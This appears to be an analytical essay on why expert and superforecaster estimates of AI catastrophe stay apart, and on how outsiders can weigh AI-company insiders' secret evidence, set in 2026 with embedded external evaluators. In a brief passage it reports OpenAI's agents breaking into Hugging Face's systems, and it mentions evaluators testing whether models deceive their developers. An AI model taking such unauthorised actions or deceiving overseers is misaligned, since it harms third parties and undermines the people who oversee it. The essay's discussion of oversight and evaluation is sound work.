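The institute also announced a longitudinal panel that collects experts' predictions of AI progress. Such a panel can show whether opinions move together as evidence becomes public, but by itself it can't show whether panellists have learned from each other, because they may just be reading the same news.

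MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, which normally involves several rounds. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms, so these figures aren't comparable with forecasts of extinction. MIT's summary doesn't show whether the estimates changed between rounds, so it provides no evidence on whether the experts converged.

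The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Four explanations compared

Neither too little time nor too little communication seems to explain why the disagreement persisted. The collaboration gave participants longer and better-organised discussion than the tournament, with moderators and regular calls, but the ratio between the two groups' medians again fell by about a third. The sceptics put in over twice as many hours as the concerned group, yet their median hardly moved. Aaronson calculated that two ideal reasoners with a common prior would usually get within 10 points of each other after exchanging about a page of numbers, and the tournament's participants wrote five million words.

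Even so, 31 hours is less than a working week. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that understanding an opponent's arguments more deeply may take longer than learning to summarise them. They call their evidence against poor engagement "moderate", which seems right.

If the two sides differed only in their private information, exchanging numbers should have brought their estimates together. Suppose two ideal reasoners share a prior and hold the final medians, 20% and 0.12%. After the first says 20%, the chance that the second says 0.12% and the first then repeats 20% is at most about 1 in 200, by the inequality of Di Tillio and colleagues. This figure overstates the case against private information as the only cause, because the medians describe groups rather than individuals, and because the institute chose to study this dispute after the tournament had failed to settle it.

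The closing survey provides more direct evidence. The concerned group gave six main arguments for higher risk. None of them depends on secret information, and the sceptics listed largely the same arguments when they summarised the other side. Some participants may have had knowledge that they couldn't put into words, but anyone who trusted them could still have learned it from their forecasts.

Differing priors fit the results better, because the two sides largely understood each other's arguments and still disagreed. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others, as when humans spread and large mammals died out on most continents. Each side can accept the other's starting point and still disagree about which is the better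 guide to AI, much as two people can disagree about whether to spread probability evenly over a cube's edge length or its volume. Differing priors would also explain why the groups in the tournament disagreed about nuclear extinction but not about asteroids.

However, nobody measured the participants' priors before they had studied AI, so some of the apparent differences in priors may come from different careers and reading. The samples are also highly selected. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't join the tournament because they thought the experts were wrong, and he suspected that some of the most worried experts had been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. The people who stayed out may disagree even more than those who joined.

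Distrust should make people learn more from their own side than from their opponents, and there are signs of this. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants would probably take such a change as a sign that surprising new information had come to light. That is how ideal reasoners treat the opinions of people they trust. (A change of mind is also news, while an opponent's familiar opinion isn't.)

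Participants' opinions of each other were mixed but not hostile. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some thought the other side had misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong. One sceptic wrote that the concerned group "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity".

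People with a shared prior would need to distrust some of the reasoning a great deal to remain at 20% and 0.12% once those credences were common knowledge. If only the sceptics' reasoning were in doubt, it would have to fail in about 20% of the situations compatible with what was common knowledge, weighted by the prior. If only the concerned group's reasoning were in doubt, it would have to fail in more than 99% of those situations. Doubts about particular mistakes could hardly add up to that much, but a general objection to a way of reasoning could. The sceptics had such an objection, since they tended to doubt that theoretical arguments with many steps are useful for forecasting. The concerned group was more willing to rely on such arguments.

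This objection can also be treated as a difference in priors about how often long theoretical arguments turn out to be right, so we can't use the two exchanges to separate differing priors from distrust. The Forecasting Research Institute proposes to study whether people who rely on such arguments about AI also do so in other debates, and whether they forecast more or less accurately than others. If one group forecast more accurately, the other would have a reason to change how it weighs the arguments, even without new information about AI.

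## 2023 to 2026: what follows for camps that say their evidence on AI risk cannot be shared

None of the main arguments that divided the forecasters depended on secret information. Elsewhere in the dispute over AI risk, some people say they have evidence they can't share, including some who work at the companies that build the most advanced systems. The agreement theorems apply directly to such claims, because ideal reasoners with a common prior can learn from each other's credences without seeing the evidence.

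### Who claims hidden evidence

AI companies are the most open about saying they cannot share their evidence. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), wrote that "we can't publicly share all the information relevant to our safety work", because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Three weeks later, its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended removing much of the evidence from an outside assessment of the company. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made the assessment harder to check, but thought that publishing what was driving Anthropic's progress would show other developers how to speed up too.

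Evidence about an unreleased model is unshareable only temporarily. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on an accidentally leaked draft announcement in which Anthropic called an unreleased model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Outsiders could not test this claim at the time. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff could use the model, Mythos Preview, for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

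Other people rely on a trained sense of where the technology is going. In a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI's abilities had risen smoothly "behind the volatility and public speculation" and that AI might be one or two years from building its own successors. He states these as judgements and doesn't appeal to hidden evidence. A commentator, Ojha, makes that appeal in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, describing Amodei as "unusually close to the frontier".

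Sceptics tend to cite experience. When Anthropic gave six outside researchers access to its systems, the security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit such a company. "I've seen this pattern in security audits of large environments," he explained. He was doubting the audit rather than the danger from AI, but this form of argument is common. Readers without his experience must take his word for what he learned from it. The Forecasting Research Institute suggested that its participants might have converged so little because their worldviews are hard to put into words. That was the researchers' guess about the participants, which is weaker evidence than a participant's own claim.

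Few people in these camps state a credence for catastrophe, but Cowen and Hanson point out that the agreement theorems don't require exact numbers. If two people have common knowledge that one is at least as worried as the other, the averages in Aumann's proof imply that their credences are equal. A common prior and full mutual trust would therefore rule out even a vague standing disagreement in which it is common knowledge which camp is more worried.

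### What a percentage conveys

Suppose Ruth and Paul share a prior of 5% for a catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 19. Ruth sees something inside her company that raises her estimate to 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, so her evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 8.1. Paul has spent years watching organisations try to use AI, and his experience has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, which lowers his estimate to 1.3%. Their evidence is independent, and neither can share it.

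Paul and Ruth tell each other their credences. Paul multiplies his odds by 8.1, Ruth multiplies hers by 1/4, and both arrive at 9.7%. Averaging their credences would have given about 16%. Her evidence doubles the odds about three times and his halves them twice, so the combined evidence roughly doubles the prior odds. The blog post *Aumann-agreement is common* makes the same point with log-odds, which can be added together.

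Secrecy therefore explains why Ruth and Paul began 29 points apart, but it doesn't explain any gap that remains after each has taken the other's number into account. If a gap remains, at least one of them must doubt the other, or they must have started from different priors.

Paul may suspect that Ruth is exaggerating, that she misread what she saw, or that her evidence comes from something he has already counted. Suppose that, after hearing her number, he thinks there is only an even chance that it is informative. He should then average 9.7% and 1.3%, which gives 5.5%. If Ruth has the same doubt about his experience, she ends at about 20%. Their doubts account for all of the remaining 14-point gap.

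Because Paul's credence is a weighted average, it will stay near its starting point only if he has very large doubts about Ruth's number. To stay below 2%, he must think the number has less than about an 8% chance of being informative. An outsider who hears an alarmed insider and barely changes his credence is therefore making a strong claim about insiders, whether or not he realises it.

### Five insiders who saw one result

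Paul might be more impressed if five people at Ruth's company all said 30%. How impressed he should be depends on how much of their evidence is the same.

If all five saw the same test result, Paul learns about it from the first to speak, and the others add nothing. Given that result, each of them would say 30% whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so each further statement has a likelihood ratio of 1. If each had an independent finding, he would multiply his odds by 8.1 five times. In the middle row of this table, they share a finding with a ratio of 4, and each also has one of her own with a ratio of about 2.

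| What the five insiders share | Combined likelihood ratio | Paul's credence |
|---|---|---|
| All their evidence | 8.1 | 9.7% |
| Only the finding with a ratio of 4 | 140 | 65% |
| Nothing | 35,800 | 99.8% |

The five credences are the same in all three rows, so Paul can't tell from them which row he is in. He has to ask where the evidence came from, and Ruth may be able to tell him without revealing what the evidence is.

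Staff at one company are likely to be near the top row, because they use the same unreleased models, look at the same charts and talk to one another. Their agreement still shows that the alarming reading of the result wasn't one person's mistake. If Paul had been at 5.5% because he doubted Ruth's competence, four colleagues who reached the same reading separately could bring him close to 9.7%, but not past it.

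Outsiders' evidence overlaps too. METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which experienced software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. A hundred sceptics who rely on that trial share one piece of evidence, and it concerns models that are now old.

### Is the insider any good at reading the evidence?

Competence is a question of fact, so it is another thing for Ruth and Paul to agree on, as Cowen and Hanson argued about eyesight. Secrecy makes this harder but not hopeless, because many inside claims can be checked within months. Suppose a good judge of unreleased models is right about them 80% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time, and Paul starts with an even chance that Ruth is a good judge. If her next five predictions prove correct when the models are released, that chance rises to 91% and his credence in a catastrophe rises from 5.5% to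 8.9%, even though she has told him nothing about the secret evidence behind her own estimate of 30%.

The record is mixed. In the METR trial, developers believed that AI was making them faster when it was making them slower, so first-hand experience can be wrong even about the direction of an effect. In autumn 2026, Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated in interviews and informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that the company's overall progress had roughly doubled. The two figures measure different things, since writing code 12 times faster doesn't help much if experiments take as long as before. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to treat an insider's sense of speed as a measurement.

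Well-informed outsiders were also wrong on the same question, but in the opposite direction. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30% this year.

A good record of forecasting next month's model may be weak evidence that someone can forecast the end of the century. In the forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-run risk.

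### Where did she start?

The example so far assumes that Paul knows Ruth began at 5%. If he doesn't know her prior, he can't infer the strength of her evidence from her 30% credence. If she was already at 20% when she joined the company, what she saw there has a likelihood ratio of only 1.7, and he should move from 1.3% to 2.2%. If she joined at 1%, the ratio is 42, and he should move to 36%.

This matters in practice because people who are worried about AI often choose to work on its safety, so some of the alarm inside a laboratory will predate the staff's arrival. If Ruth wrote down a forecast before she had access, she can show it to Paul, and it will be a more reliable record of her earlier view than her memory.

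### Who speaks, and why

Paul also needs to consider how he came to hear Ruth's 30% estimate. Suppose an employee who looks at the company's internal results has an 81% chance of being alarmed if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. That gives the likelihood ratio of 8.1. Now suppose ten employees look separately, and Paul hears from one who was alarmed but doesn't learn how many of the others were. At least one of the ten will almost certainly be alarmed if a catastrophe is coming, but there is a 65% chance of that even if it isn't. If Paul can infer only that at least one was alarmed, the ratio is about 1.5 and his estimate rises only to 2%. He would learn much more from a poll of all ten than from an essay by the most worried one.

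Incentives can do as much damage. Suppose Paul thought beforehand that Ruth had an even chance of being the sort of person who would say 30% whatever she saw. An honest insider would usually have seen nothing alarming and said something lower, so hearing 30% makes him more suspicious. He ends at 2.1%. (In the earlier calculation he still gave her an even chance *after* hearing her, which is a much milder doubt.)

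It isn't clear whether AI companies have more incentive to exaggerate the danger or to play it down. Talk of dangerous power makes a product sound powerful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, but the same talk invites regulation. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as "a positioning statement", while Ojha rejected the idea that he was stoking fear to protect his market position. Paul needs to ask how much more likely the statement was if the danger is real than if it isn't, and he can do that without settling who is right about Amodei's motives. By that test, a statement that goes against the speaker's own interests is stronger evidence. Resigning from a well-paid job to issue a warning is harder to explain as marketing than a chief executive's essay.

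Employees may also have reasons to keep quiet. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who it said had violated policies on handling sensitive company information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. If staff fear such consequences, their silence is poor evidence that nothing alarming is happening inside a company.

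Selection and incentives affect sceptics too. A consultant who is hired when AI projects fail will see many failures and may never hear from companies whose projects succeed.

Another selection effect concerns the disputes themselves. *Aumann-agreement is common* observes that people constantly adopt one another's beliefs about train times and ferry tickets, and don't call it disagreement when one of them knew and the other didn't. They mostly use the word for cases where trust has already failed. An argument over AI risk that has lasted for years is likely to be such a case, so distrust in it is unsurprising.

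### An outsider who is allowed to look

If Paul's trouble is that he can't judge Ruth's reading of her evidence, a third person he trusts, Nora, could inspect it and report only her own reading. Suppose Paul is 90% sure that Nora is competent and honest, and leaves Ruth's own word aside. If Nora finds the same ratio of 8.1, his probability of the catastrophe becomes 8.8%. If she finds a ratio of only 2, it becomes 2.4%. Nora's report reduces his doubt about how to read Ruth's evidence, but it adds no further evidence about the catastrophe, so he mustn't count her as a second witness.

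An evaluator who has tested AI systems from the outside and then reads the inside data can also notice things that an exchange of credences would miss, because she has both sets of evidence. Two people who state only percentages can agree and still overlook what their combined evidence would show, as with the two dice.

Between August and October 2026, METR examined private evidence at Anthropic to assess how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, because AI that greatly accelerates AI development could produce dangerous abilities suddenly. Anthropic showed METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and forecasts, and let it conduct about 15 interviews. METR then submitted a report of roughly 100 pages, from which Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic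 in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but left METR free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

METR chiefly concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR also said that a marked acceleration would have been surprising, since research tends to give diminishing returns, but that most of those who worked on the project accepted it after seeing the internal evidence. Knowing that they changed their minds is more useful to Paul than the conclusion alone, because it gives him some idea of how strong the hidden evidence was.

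Mowshowitz was puzzled that so many people found the report surprising. People with inside information had been saying loudly that it was alarming, so he argued that readers should already have expected those who saw it to react that way. This is Aumann's reasoning applied to a whole industry, and it is a fair criticism of anyone who gave the insiders' alarm no weight. But the alarm need not have conveyed everything the insiders knew. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just under 2 and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,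 research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The public statement was true, but readers could not have worked out from it that the estimate was so close to 2.

METR's staff still disagreed among themselves after seeing the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Some of the disagreement that outsiders blame on secrecy would evidently remain after full disclosure. METR also conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

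How much Nora's endorsement is worth depends on how readily she would have withheld it. On this METR has a record:

- In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risks and found its redactions justified on balance.
- In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on risks from automated research and did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion. Among other faults, it relied on a small staff survey.
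- In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Paul would learn nothing from a reviewer who always approved, but he learns a good deal when one who has publicly criticized the company's reasoning agrees with it.

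### The evaluators of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies give "embedded" evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem behind the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems, because it arose much earlier in development.

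By late November both companies had begun. The main terms, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are these:

| Evaluator | Company | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
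| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports. OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

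Two more pilots are under way at OpenAI. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

The OpenAI programme drew immediate criticism. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but thought they fell short of Altman's promise.

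These restrictions bring back the selection problem. If the company decides what Nora sees, her credence reflects what the company chose to show her, and she has to allow for that just as Paul had to allow for hearing only from alarmed employees. The right to describe the restrictions helps, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Under the agreement, Apollo can't publish something its staff learned in conversation if OpenAI won't confirm it and Apollo can't establish it independently. But Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it, and a reader can draw some conclusion from that.

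Evaluators vary in their independence from the AI companies, which choose who evaluates them. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, though it accepts access and free use of their models. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is paid for the work and already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess.

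The more basic limitation for Ruth and Paul's dispute is that evaluators are asked a different question. Under the published terms, they assess whether models deceive their developers, whether monitoring works and how well internal tests are designed. No one has asked them to inspect the hidden evidence and report their credence in catastrophe by the end of the century.

### The best case on each side

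Ruth's best argument is that she has seen Paul's evidence and he hasn't seen hers. In the calculation that gave 9.7%, his experience was new to her. But much of what sceptics cite is public, including failed deployments, the METR trial and the long record of failed predictions about AI. If she had already allowed for everything Paul knows when she reached 30%, she learns nothing from his number, and the right answer for both of them is 30%. She would then be entitled not to move, like the expert in a didactic dialogue.

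She can add that later evidence has favored people in her position on at least one question. Insiders said that AI was accelerating their research, and most members of an outside team that hadn't expected this came to agree after examining the data. Her reason for secrecy is also respectable, because evidence about what speeds up AI development could itself speed it up. The experiments suggest that Paul probably gives her claims too little weight, as people generally do with information that isn't their own.

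Paul's best argument is that the secrets have little bearing on most of the disagreement. An AI company has private knowledge of what its models can do, how quickly they are improving and how they misbehave in tests. The forecasters who disagreed about extinction differed mainly over other questions, such as how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to it, whether killing everyone would remain difficult and how well society would respond. Ruth's access gives her some evidence on the first question and very little on the others.

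This objection is serious because the sceptical forecasters already gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. If a secret made them certain of that and changed nothing else, it could raise their estimate of a catastrophe by a factor of at most 1.1. To justify a ratio of 8.1, Ruth's evidence must bear on when AI becomes that capable or on what happens afterwards. Timing could matter a great deal to these sceptics, whose median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450. So an insider who wants to persuade them should say which of these questions her evidence concerns and how much it changed her view, which she can usually do without revealing the evidence.

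Paul can also deny that his experience is public. Someone who has spent ten years installing software in hospitals knows things about how slowly institutions change that a researcher at an AI company may never have learned. If so, his evidence is as unshareable as hers, and they have the same duty to move towards each other's views.
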